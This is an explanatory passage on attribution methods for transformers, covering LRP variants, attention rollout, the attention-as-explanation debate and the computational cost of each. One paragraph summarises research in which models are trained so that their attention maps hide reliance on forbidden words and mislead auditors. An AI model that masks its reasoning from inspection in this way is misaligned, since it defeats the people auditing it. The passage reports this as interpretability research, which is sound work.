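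When a model multiplies two values, gradient times input assigns them twice as much relevance in total as their product has. For f = a × b with a = 2 and b = 3, a gets 2 × 3 = 6 and b gets 3 × 2 = 6, which adds up to 12, although the output is 6. Attention contains two such products. The first multiplies a query vector for the position that gathers information by a key vector for each position it can draw on, which gives matching scores. A softmax turns these scores into attention weights, and the second product multiplies the weights by the value vectors.

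The softmax creates a further difficulty because part of its output doesn't come from its inputs. If all N matching scores are zero, it still gives every position a weight of 1/N.

For a whole attention head, Ali and colleagues derive the following balance, under the simplifying assumption that the matching scores and token vectors average to zero under the attention weights:

relevance at the inputs = relevance at the outputs + 2 × Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x)ᵀ ∂f/∂yⱼ

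Here yⱼ is the head's output at position j, and Covⱼ(q, x) is the covariance between the matching scores q and the token vectors x under that position's attention weights. The model computes q from x, so the two are likely to vary together and the extra term is rarely zero. As a result, the explanation gives some heads too much weight and others too little.

The failure is worse in layer normalisation. If Var is the variance of the input vector and δ the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, then

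relevance at the inputs = (1 − Var / (Var + δ)) × relevance at the outputs

With a variance of 1 and the common choice δ = 0.000001, one millionth of the relevance remains after it passes back through layer normalisation. The sum of gradient times input over a vector is the rate at which the score changes as the whole vector is scaled up. Layer normalisation cancels almost all of this scaling, so the rate is close to zero.

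For example, the vector (3, 1) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so normalization turns it into (1, −1). When δ is negligible, any vector whose first entry is larger than its second also becomes (1, −1). If the target score is the first normalized entry, its gradient is therefore zero, and both entries of (3, 1) receive a score of 0.

Ali and colleagues confirmed the problem on two trained transformers, one that classifies the sentiment of film reviews and one that classifies handwritten digits. They added up the input scores from gradient times input and compared the total with the model's output. For the digits, the total and the output were almost anticorrelated, so the scores can't be shares of the output.

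Earlier work avoided these problems or failed to solve them. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to rank attention heads and stopped the propagation at the heads, before the input. Achtibat and colleagues find that other attempts to apply the standard rules to attention led to numerical instability or unfaithful maps.

### Conservative propagation

Ali and colleagues propose treating the attention weights as constants while computing the explanation. Later papers call their method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. With fixed weights pᵢⱼ, an attention head is a linear layer, and the basic rule applies:

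Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Suppose a position attends to two tokens with weights of ¾ and ¼, and the tokens have scalar values of 8 and 4. The output is 6 + 1 = 7. If this is the target score, CP-LRP assigns a relevance of 6 to the first value and 1 to the second. The queries and keys receive no relevance.

In layer normalisation, the method treats the standard deviation as a constant. In the example above, the first output is then ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1, so the two entries receive relevance of 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the score.

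On the two trained transformers, this method's scores added up to nearly the right total, and Ali and colleagues attribute the small differences to biases. Their implementation kept the ordinary derivative for the activation functions in the feed-forward layers. Arras and colleagues date the first version with LRP rules throughout a transformer to 2023.

Because CP-LRP holds the attention weights fixed, it explains the output given the pattern of attention, but not the pattern itself. If a word affects the output only by making the model attend to another word, CP-LRP assigns it no relevance.

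### AttnLRP

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al.) also propagates relevance through the attention weights to the queries and keys, which requires a rule for each operation along that path.

For a product, each factor receives half of the relevance. The Shapley–Shubik method gives the same split with a baseline of zero, because each factor gets credit for the whole product in one of the two orders. Let Aⱼᵢ be the weight that position j gives to position i, Vᵢₚ an entry of the value vector at position i, and Oⱼₚ the matching entry of the output. The attention weight then receives

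R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε) × R(Oⱼₚ)

and the value entry receives the same terms, summed over j instead of p. The matching scores are products of queries and keys, so the method splits their relevance in the same way.

For the softmax, let zᵢ be the matching score that produces the weight Aᵢ. It receives

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ × (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ × Σₖ R(Aₖ))

In the example with weights of ¾ and ¼, the two values now receive relevance of 3 and 0.5, and the two weights receive the same amounts. Matching scores of 1.10 and 0 would produce these weights. The first score receives 1.10 × (3 − ¾ × 3.5) ≈ 0.41, which its query and key share equally. This relevance is positive because the first token has the higher value, so more attention to it raises the output. The second score receives 0 because the score itself is 0.

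Of the 3.5 relevance assigned to the attention weights, only 0.41 passed back through the softmax. A hidden bias in the softmax rule absorbs the other 3.09, which is 44% of the output. Achtibat and colleagues defend this bias because a softmax has a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero. They also found that most variants enforcing strict conservation here can be numerically unstable. AttnLRP therefore gives up some conservation to account for the attention pattern.

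Under the softmax rule, adding 1 to both matching scores would also change their relevance from 0.41 and 0 to about 0.79 and −0.38, even though the weights and output would stay the same. The equal split for products has a similar weakness. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that its results depend on how the software groups three factors. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) addresses a separate gap in the handling of positional encodings, which mark each token's position.

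For layer normalisation, AttnLRP uses the same treatment as CP-LRP but derives it from a Taylor expansion, a linear approximation of a function around a chosen reference point. It expands the normalisation step around zero, which loses no relevance, whereas expanding around the actual input would lose nearly all of it, as with gradient times input. For the softmax, however, Achtibat and colleagues expand around the actual input and accept the resulting bias term. The theory shows that each rule is a possible decomposition of its operation, but it doesn't determine which reference point to use, and much of the argument for a particular choice is based on how well the resulting maps perform.

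### The rules as a modified backward pass

Ali and colleagues compute relevance scores by running ordinary gradient times input on a slightly altered model, so software doesn't need to compute relevance layer by layer. They alter the model with detach(), a function in the programming library PyTorch that makes the backward pass treat a quantity as a constant without changing the results of the forward pass.

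Arras and colleagues extend the trick to AttnLRP and prove that it reproduces the rules described above when the stabiliser is zero. In the following list, square brackets mark the detached quantities:

- **Attention in CP-LRP:** multiply the values by [attention weights].
- **Layer normalisation:** divide by [standard deviation].
- **Activation function g:** replace g(z) with z × [g(z)/z].
- **Equal split of a product:** replace ab with ½ab + [½ab].
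- **Softmax in AttnLRP:** change nothing, because the rule is already gradient times input.
- **z⁺ rule:** replace the sum z with z⁺ × [z/z⁺], where z⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions.

The last item holds in the small network. Inside h₂, the positive contributions add up to 2x₁ = 2 and the full sum is 1, so the altered unit computes 2x₁ × [½]. Its value is still 1, but the gradient of y is now 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Multiplying by the inputs, 1 and 2, gives 3 and 2 as before.

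This form of LRP avoids dividing by zⱼ, so the linear layers need no stabiliser. It also clarifies how propagation methods differ from gradient methods. Each of these rules gives the exact gradient times input of a function that matches the model at the given input but generally not at other inputs.

Relevance propagation is also used beyond classifiers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses it to score the inputs of a trained forecasting model, then averages the absolute scores over many examples to get one overall score per input. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) implements relevance propagation by following the graph of operations that the automatic differentiation library has already recorded, starting from the output. The software normally passes relevance to an operation's inputs only after the operation has received relevance from everything that uses its result.

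### Vision transformers

Achtibat and colleagues found clearly visible noise in LRP maps for vision transformers but not for large language models. They therefore use the γ rule for the linear layers of vision models and the epsilon rule for language models. They list the need to tune γ as one of the method's limitations.

*Playing the Network Backward* also adapts the αβ rule to a vision transformer and holds the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does. A temperature setting controls how strongly relevance concentrates on the largest contributions. In h₁ of the small network, contributions of 1 and 2 normally receive shares of ⅓ and ⅔. At a temperature of ½, the calculation squares the contributions first, so the shares become ⅕ and ⅘.

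Vision transformers cut the image into square patches, and attribution maps often show traces of this grid. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) proposes a method for removing these traces. The method first splits each layer's gradient into two parts. For example, GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, multiplies its input z by a factor that depends on z. At z = 1, its slope is 1.08, of which 0.84 is the factor itself and 0.24 comes from the factor changing with z. The method keeps only the first part, 0.84.

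The method does the same for attention and layer normalisation by holding the attention weights and standard deviations fixed. Up to this point it closely resembles CP-LRP with the identity rule for activation functions. This produces one multiplier for each number in the image.

DAVE then repeats the calculation on 50 copies of the image, each randomly rotated by up to 20 degrees in either direction and with a little random noise added. It rotates each set of multipliers back to the original position, averages them, and multiplies the average by the image. An object's multipliers turn with the object, so they line up again when rotated back. Traces of the patch grid largely average out because the grid stays in place when the image turns, which leaves its traces at different angles after they are rotated back.

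Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the grid-like components contribute to the model's behaviour, but they remove them because these components vary little from image to image and so do little to explain any single prediction. Removing them makes the map easier to read but leaves out part of what the model computed.

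## What is gained by tracing the whole path from input to output?

A backward pass traces the whole computation from output to input, while attention weights cover only one step of it. Bastings and Filippova's case against using attention as an explanation is based on this difference. People usually look at attention weights to learn which input words mattered for a prediction, but the weights apply to vectors in which earlier layers may already have mixed several words.

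Suppose a sentiment classifier processes *not good*, and an early layer copies the negation into the vector at *good*. If a later attention step gives that vector a weight of 0.9, most readers would conclude that the model relied on *good*, even though most of the information it used from that position came from *not*. A backward pass traces the output back through the early layer to the embedding of *not*.

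Bastings and Filippova limit their argument to developers who want a faithful importance score for each input word. They still think the role of attention is worth studying, and they accept that attention maps may help users who have other goals. They find it ironic that researchers check attention weights against gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients enough to use them as the reference could use them directly.

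### The attention debate

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) provides evidence that this mixing matters. Jain and Wallace trained text models with different encoders, the part of the model that produces the vectors for attention to weigh. One encoder was a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions and mixes information between words. Another transformed each word separately. They ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The mean tau for a data set or class ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with the BiLSTM, and from 0.48 to 0.84 with the encoder that kept words separate.

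When the encoder keeps words separate, gradients and attention agree closely partly because of how Jain and Wallace computed the gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, so each word's gradient is its attention weight times a derivative that involves only that word, and the two rankings are likely to be similar. Leave-one-out scores avoid this problem and show the same pattern. Their mean tau with attention ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 for the BiLSTM and was about 0.375 higher on average for the encoder that kept words separate.

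Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained models directly. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to *waste*. They found a very different set of weights that emphasised *was* but gave the same prediction, 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They concluded that highlighting *waste* as the reason for the prediction is misleading.

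In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the correlation results but reject this second argument. A model learns to compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so weights inserted from outside are not an explanation that any trained model has produced. Searching separately for each text also makes alternative weights easy to find, because an average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and so 179 weights that can be adjusted to preserve a single output.

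Some of the tasks hardly needed attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave every word the same weight, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) for sorting news articles into business and world news fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Changing the weights in such a task can't reveal much about how well attention explains a model's predictions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained entire models to make the original predictions with different attention weights. This worked, but the new weights differed less from the originals than those in Jain and Wallace's search. They also used both sets of weights to guide a simpler network that sees each word without its context. On short review sentences, this network had an F1 score of 0.824 with the original weights and 0.592 with the alternative ones. For detecting diabetes from hospital records, the scores were 0.753 and 0.503, though there was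 no real difference on a task about types of anaemia. The learned weights therefore usually contain information about which words are important for the task. This doesn't show that they are faithful, because weights can be useful to a second network without describing how the first one reached its answer.

The alternative weights may also be specific to classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that adversarial training failed to produce alternative attention weights for either question answering or natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

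Pruthi and colleagues trained models, including BERT, to put little attention on certain "impermissible" words (*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, 2019). The models kept relying on those words, and people found the resulting attention maps believable. This is possible because mixing lets information from an impermissible word reach the output through a permitted word's vector. An auditor who checked only the attention weights could miss this reliance.

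*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that most of the debate concerned encoder models for classification. In newer language models, gradients are not always more faithful than attention. In *ICE* (2026), gradients were more faithful for LFM2 on French text (73.4% against 59.6%), but attention was slightly more faithful for Qwen on German text (82.7% against 80.4%).

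*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions that forbid a model to use a particular word, gives a clearer example of what attention weights can miss. The weights show where the model gathered information, but in cases where it was otherwise very likely to use the word, they were nearly the same whether or not it followed the instruction. Attention to the word's mention in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed.

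### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema, in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), proposed a way to follow attention through the whole network. Their method, attention rollout, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. If A⁽ˡ⁾ is the matrix of attention weights in layer l, usually averaged over the attention heads, the method computes

Ã⁽ˡ⁾ = A⁽ˡ⁾ × Ã⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾

and starts from the identity matrix, in which every token draws only on itself.

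In the *not good* example, suppose that in the first layer the vector at *good* takes 0.8 of its content from *not* and 0.2 from *good*, while the vector at *not* draws only on itself. The next layer gives a weight of 0.9 to the vector at *good* and 0.1 to the vector at *not*. Rollout assigns 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82 to *not* and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to *good*. Abnar and Zuidema also account for residual connections. They found that rollout agreed with input gradients and with scores from blanking out tokens better than raw attention did.

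Rollout assumes that tokens combine linearly in proportion to the attention weights, as the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) explains. Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. Even if the value vector at *not* had no effect on the score, rollout would still assign 0.82 to *not*. You et al. point to earlier work in which transformers performed surprisingly well with hard-coded attention patterns instead of learned ones. This suggests that much of what the model has learned is in the parts rollout leaves out.

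The target score doesn't appear in the formula either, so a sentiment classifier gets the same rollout map for "positive" as for "negative". Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), combine attention with LRP relevance and gradients to produce a separate map for each class. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses rollout, but only to describe how attention spreads information, and cautions that this differs from exactly how the model's internal vectors evolve.

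Gradients and LRP cover the value vectors and feed-forward layers. But their signal can pass through every operation and still assign too little credit to some of them, or end somewhere the map doesn't show.

### Relevance that goes to positions

A transformer needs information about the order of its tokens as well as their content, so some models add a position vector P to each token or patch embedding E before the first layer. Suppose one entry has E = 3 and P = 1, and their sum receives a relevance of 8. The basic LRP rule assigns 6 to the content (E) and 2 to the position (P). A map that includes only the content omits the 2. *Revisiting LRP* reports that position accounted for 16.75% of the relevance in the Tiny version of the vision transformer DeiT, 22.39% in the Small version and 9.22% in the Base version.

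Many language models instead add position information inside every attention layer. Rotary encoding rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, while ALiBi adds a distance-based term to each matching score. Earlier LRP methods treat these quantities as constants and give them no relevance.

*Revisiting LRP* shows the consequence with a simple two-token model. The query, key and value weights are zero, the value vector is a constant b, and ALiBi alone determines the attention. Without the softmax, the last position attends to the first token with a weight of 1, so the output is b. Standard LRP gives both tokens a score of zero, which the paper describes as unfaithful.

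The words themselves should score zero, because replacing either one would leave the output unchanged. But deleting the first token would change the output from b to 0. An attribution map over word embeddings can't show that a token mattered because of its position rather than its meaning.

The proposed repair treats each input as a token with a separate position entry for every layer. For rotary encoding, it passes half the relevance of each rotated query and key to the rotation. A token's final score is the sum of the positive relevance in its embedding and its position entries. Because this discards negative relevance, the scores in the final map may not add up to the target score, even though the argument for the repair starts from conservation.

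The repair generally improved results in tests that mask tokens or patches in order of relevance. For Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the score on one such test rose from 0.779 with AttnLRP to 0.796 with the repair. Position relevance alone scored 0.771, almost as high as AttnLRP. With rotary encoding, however, position relevance comes from the queries and keys, which also depend on the words, so it doesn't measure word order alone.

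Results for DeiT were mixed. When the test masked the least relevant patches first, the repair improved the accuracy measure by about 4 points on average. When it masked the most relevant patches first, the repaired maps did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons, by up to 1.2 points.

### How the softmax hides important scores

Credit can also disappear inside attention when several tokens provide the same information. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *GIM*. In their example, three positions have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Removing the first position's matching score makes the softmax shift its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output remains 1. Removing only the second score has no effect either. Removing both moves all the weight to the third position, and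 the output falls to 0.

Leave-one-out tests on the individual scores therefore suggest that neither matters. The gradient has the same problem. Let aⱼ be a matching score, sⱼ the resulting attention weight, and gⱼ the derivative of the target score z with respect to that weight. Then

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × (gⱼ − Σₖ sₖgₖ)

The sum is the average of the derivatives, weighted by attention. If the target score is the output itself, the derivatives equal the values, and their weighted average is 1. The gradient for each of the two large scores is then 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0.

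AttnLRP's softmax rule multiplies this kind of gradient by the matching score, so it also returns zero here. The tokens still receive credit through their value vectors, but the queries and keys that directed attention to them receive none.

Edin and colleagues tested whether this happens in real models. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the two largest matching scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. They measured the effects at the attention step because later parts of the network could also compensate for the removal.

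GIM, the method of Edin and colleagues, leaves the forward pass unchanged but uses a softmax with a higher temperature in the backward pass. This makes the attention weights more even, so positions with different values influence the gradient more. For example, matching scores of 4, 4 and 0 give weights of about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009. With values of 1, 1 and 0, the gradient for each score of 4 is 0.0045. At their temperature of 2, the weights become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the gradient rises to about 0.015. If all three values were the same, the gradient would be zero at any temperature.

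GIM also holds the scale factor in layer normalisation fixed, as CP-LRP does, and halves the gradient where two quantities multiply, as AttnLRP does. Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven language models and six data sets. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is the average proportion of the output lost as the highest-scoring tokens are replaced one by one, so higher values are better. The table gives the results for FEVER, a fact-checking data set. AttnLRP has no results for the Gemma models.

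| Model | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.17 | – | 0.42 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.22 | – | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
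| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

GIM does much better than gradient times input on every model here, but it has at most a small lead over AttnLRP. Fixing the layer normalisation and halving the gradients already improved substantially on gradient times input. The temperature change improved the scores further for most models but sometimes made those for Qwen 2.5 1.5B less faithful. Edin and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that correcting self-repair caused the gains, because the temperature also affects the backward pass in other ways.

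They justify giving credit to both redundant scores by analogy with a firing squad. If two soldiers fire fatal shots at once, both are responsible, even though either shot alone would have killed the prisoner. By the same reasoning, a component that would have contributed only if another were removed deserves no credit. This definition of "importance" is a choice, and it differs from the one behind leave-one-out scores, which measure what would change if one input were removed.

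### When the grouping of a product changes the scores

Products create the opposite problem for leave-one-out scores, because every factor is necessary. You et al. use the function y = x₁x₂x₃ with inputs of 2, 3 and 4. The output is 24, and setting any input to zero makes the output zero. Each input therefore has a leave-one-out score of 24, so the scores add up to 72.

AttnLRP's equal-split rule divides a total of 24 among the three inputs. If the software computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the first split gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, and the second gives 6 each to x₁ and x₂, so the final scores are (6, 6, 12). If the software computes x₁(x₂x₃), the same procedure gives (12, 6, 6). The order of multiplication therefore changes whether the first or the last input is scored as more important.

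The two programs compute the same function, so giving them different attributions violates implementation invariance. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives (8, 8, 8) for both, as would an equal three-way split. You et al. suggest a similar remedy for transformers, treating larger parts of the attention mechanism as a single block during propagation.

You et al. tested the effect of grouping on a small network that classifies handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. The network uses linear attention, which omits the softmax, so the software can group the multiplication of queries, keys and values in either of two ways without changing the result. With the same trained weights, the correlation between the maps from the two groupings was 1.0 for Integrated Gradients and 0.79 for AttnLRP.

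Integrated Gradients is implementation invariant, but its maps still didn't match leave-one-out scores. The correlation was −0.37, compared with 0.07 and −0.07 for AttnLRP under the two orders. In a standard transformer, the softmax separates the two multiplications, so software can't regroup them in this way. The experiment shows a flaw in the rule for products, but not how large the effect is in ordinary language models.

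### Jumps between experts

Integrated Gradients can lose completeness in a mixture-of-experts model. Some layers of such a model contain several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If the router switches experts between the baseline and the real input, the gradients don't capture the resulting jump in the output.

Integrated Gradients misses changes in output that happen at a jump. For example, let f(x) = x below 1 and f(x) = x + 1 from 1 upwards. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 3. The slope is 1 on both sides of the jump, so Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 2. The score leaves out the jump of 1, which is a third of the total change, and using more steps can't recover it.

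*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) measured this gap, called the completeness residual, in the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE. The residual is the absolute difference between the sum of the scores and the change in output, as a percentage of that change. Across 60 questions, the median residual was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. In a smooth model, it should shrink toward zero as the number of steps increases.

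Nguyen then froze the routing, so that every step used the experts selected for the real input. The median residual fell to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. With 200 steps, the residual was lower than with recomputed routing on 57 of the 60 questions. Pilot tests on two other mixture-of-experts models gave similar results, though freezing did not bring their residuals close to zero either. On a linear model, the same software had a relative error below 0.00001, so a simple programming error is unlikely to explain the residual.

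The one-input function shows a drawback of freezing. If we keep the choice made at x = 2, the function becomes x + 1 everywhere, and its value at the baseline rises from 0 to 1. The output now changes by 2 between the baseline and x = 2, which matches the score of x exactly. But the score was already 2 before freezing. Only the baseline output has changed, and x still gets no credit for triggering the jump. Like CP-LRP with its fixed attention weights, frozen routing explains the output given the model's choice of experts, but not the choice itself.

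A large residual doesn't make the scores useless, either. On OLMoE, Nguyen's rankings of tokens beat random rankings for 91% of the generated tokens in deletion tests and 78% in insertion tests, which restore the highest-scoring tokens first. The correlation between the residual and the advantage over random rankings was −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion, so smaller residuals were only weakly associated with better rankings.

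Checking the total can reveal a programming error or too few integration steps, but it cannot verify the individual scores. Adding 5 to one token's score and subtracting 5 from another's would leave the total unchanged.

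## How much computation does a backward pass save?

Leave-one-out scores require a separate run of the model for every token. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all tokens, because the output being differentiated is a single number.

Consider a network with three layers, and let J₁, J₂ and J₃ be their matrices of local derivatives, numbered from the input. By the chain rule, the gradient is

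J₃ × J₂ × J₁

The score is one number, so J₃ has only one row. If we multiply the matrices from left to right, each step multiplies a row by a matrix and produces another row. When every layer is 1,000 units wide, each of these steps takes a million multiplications. If we started from the right instead, the first step would multiply two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, which takes a billion.

Changing each input slightly and rerunning the model also gives an estimate of the gradient. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) points out that this takes n + 1 runs for n inputs and is never exact, because small changes magnify rounding errors and large ones make the approximation worse. The backward method takes at most a constant multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the function itself, however many inputs there are. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) credits this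 observation, the cheap gradient principle, to Phil Wolfe. *DiffSharp* (2015), which describes a software library for computing derivatives, puts the multiple at 3 or less in typical cases.

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, so we can compare a backward pass with a forward pass by counting matrix products. In a linear layer, the forward pass multiplies the input x by the weight matrix W. The backward pass can multiply the gradient at the layer's output by W to get the gradient for x, and by x to get the gradient for W. Each of these products takes about as much computation as the layer's forward pass. Training uses both, so its backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Attribution needs only the gradient for x, so if the user turns off the weight gradients, its backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass.

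Attention is an exception because it multiplies activations by other activations. The backward pass has to propagate the signal to both factors, which takes about twice as much computation as attention's forward pass. This extra computation matters most for long prompts, where attention makes up a larger share of the total. CP-LRP avoids it by holding the attention weights fixed.

### One map for a 2,000-token prompt

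Suppose we want one attribution map for a prompt of 2,000 tokens. A plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, which is about as much computation as 2 forward passes. LRP also takes about 2 when implemented as a modified gradient, which is why *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* uses that form. Integrated Gradients repeats the gradient calculation at every step, so 50 steps take about 100. Leave-one-out scores take 2,001, one for the full prompt and one for each version with one token removed.

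Shapley values average a token's effect over all orders of adding the tokens. No computer could go through every order of 2,000 tokens, so software samples some at random. Adding the tokens in one order creates 1,999 partial prompts between the empty prompt and the full one. Even a small sample of ten orders therefore takes 19,992 forward passes, including one each for the empty and full prompts, which all orders share. Achtibat and colleagues tested KernelSHAP, which also estimates Shapley values, only on vision transformers because it needed too much computation for larger language models.

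The backward pass saves less computation when there are fewer parts to score. If the same prompt has 20 paragraphs and the user only wants to know which paragraph mattered, leave-one-out takes 21 passes, which is less computation than Integrated Gradients needs. In a model that processes text from left to right, removing a token also leaves the results for earlier tokens unchanged. Those results can be reused, so on average only about half of the prompt needs processing again.

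### Measured times

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compares the running time of its propagation method with that of activation patching, which replaces one internal activation at a time and measures the change in output. The propagation method needs one forward and one backward pass, while activation patching needs a forward pass for every component it tests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the propagation method took 5 seconds for a set of short factual sentences, and activation patching took 15. For questions about longer passages, the propagation method took 129 seconds, and activation patching took 5,371, or 42 times as long.

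LRP is slower in practice than the count of passes suggests. *Always Keep Your Promises* measured several methods on the vision transformer ViT-B-16, including DynamicLRP (the paper's own system) and GradSHAP (a sampled form of expected gradients).

| Method | Iterations per second | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 59.89 | 2.1 GB |
| DynamicLRP | 9.74 | 1.6 GB |
| AttnLRP | 6.02 | 0.96 GB |
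| GradSHAP | 3.32 | 8.6 GB |
| Integrated Gradients | – | over 12 GB |

AttnLRP took about ten times as long as gradient times input. If gradient times input takes as long as two forward passes, AttnLRP takes as long as about 20. Removing the model's 196 image patches one at a time would take 197 forward passes, so AttnLRP is about 10 times faster than patch removal, compared with about 100 times for gradient times input. On the convolutional network VGG16, two LRP programs were 5 and 7 times slower than the plain gradient. Part of the extra time probably comes from the γ rule, which has to treat positive and negative contributions separately.

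Integrated Gradients has no speed in the table because it exceeded the GPU's memory. It probably did so because the software processed many steps at once. Processing them one by one would need little more memory than computing a single gradient.

### A separate map for every answer token

Each backward pass computes the derivatives of one output number. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes this as building the table of derivatives one row at a time, with one row for each output. If we want a map for each token of a 500-token answer to the 2,000-token prompt, we need one shared forward pass and 500 backward passes, for a total of 501. Integrated Gradients needs 501 passes at each of its 50 steps.

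Leave-one-out doesn't need extra forward passes to cover more answer tokens. With the answer held fixed, a single forward pass gives the log probabilities of all 500 answer tokens, so removing one prompt token shows its effect on each of them at once. The same is true of sampled Shapley values.

| Method | One map | 500 maps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient or LRP | 2 | 501 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 100 | 25,050 |
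| Leave-one-out | 2,001 | 2,001 |
| Sampled Shapley values, 10 orders | 19,992 | 19,992 |

In the second column, each pass covers both the prompt and the answer. The plain gradient's advantage over leave-one-out falls from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 4, and Integrated Gradients takes more than 12 times as much computation as leave-one-out. This comparison slightly understates the gradient's advantage, because its maps also cover the earlier answer tokens, which leave-one-out would need 499 more passes to cover.

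### Many targets in one call

Software can combine several backward passes into one call. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed this in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* to trace how relevance moves between the layers of a language model. They wanted to measure how much each token's internal vector at an earlier layer contributed to each token's vector at a later layer. For n tokens, this would normally take n backward passes for each pair of layers.

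A backward pass starts from a single number, but each target is a vector. Tan and colleagues first run AttnLRP's modified backward pass from the model's output and store the gradient at every internal vector. They then start each target's backward pass from the dot product of the target vector and its stored gradient.

To process B targets together, the software makes B copies of the earlier layer's vectors and runs them forward as a batch. It then starts the backward signal from a different target in each copy. The copies don't interact, so one call returns B sets of scores, one per target, and the number of calls needed for n targets falls from n to n/B, rounded up.

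The amount of arithmetic stays the same. The time saved comes from using the GPU more fully, so the gain disappears once the GPU is busy. Tan and colleagues measured the following times, in seconds, for Qwen3-0.6B on one A100 GPU.

| Prompt length | B = 1 | B = 4 | B = 8 | B = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 tokens | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 252 tokens | 1.26 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 754 tokens | 2.63 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
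| 1,508 tokens | 6.23 | 3.08 | 2.67 | 3.45 |

For the shortest prompt, a batch of 16 targets was 13 times as fast as separate passes. For the longest, the best batch was a little over twice as fast, and 16 targets took longer than 8. Memory use rose in proportion to the batch size, from 89 MB to 1,290 MB for the longest prompt. These figures can't include the model's weights, which take up more than 1 GB at two bytes per weight.

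The same method would work for answer tokens. Batches of 8 would reduce the 500 backward passes to 63 calls, but based on the measurements, this would probably be only modestly faster at a total length of 2,500 tokens.

### Memory

The backward pass uses values from the forward pass, such as the inputs to each product, in reverse order, so the software must keep a record of them. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) compares this record to a tape. A removal method can discard each layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them.

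Checkpointing reduces the record by storing only some of the layers and recomputing the rest when the backward pass reaches them. In a 64-layer model, the software could store every eighth layer and recompute eight layers at a time, holding roughly 16 layers' worth of values instead of 64. This requires a second forward pass, so a map takes as much computation as about 3 forward passes instead of 2. Achtibat and colleagues describe the memory growth as logarithmic in their text but list it in a table as the square root of the number of layers, which matches this example.

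Even with checkpointing, backpropagation-based attribution needed too much memory to run on the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, at its full context of 4,096 tokens on four A100 GPUs. Removal methods could run on the same machine. The GPUs have 160 GB of memory in total, and the model's weights alone take 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. Each layer has 64 attention heads, so one layer's attention weights for 4,096 tokens take another 2.1 GB, and this figure quadruples when the context doubles.

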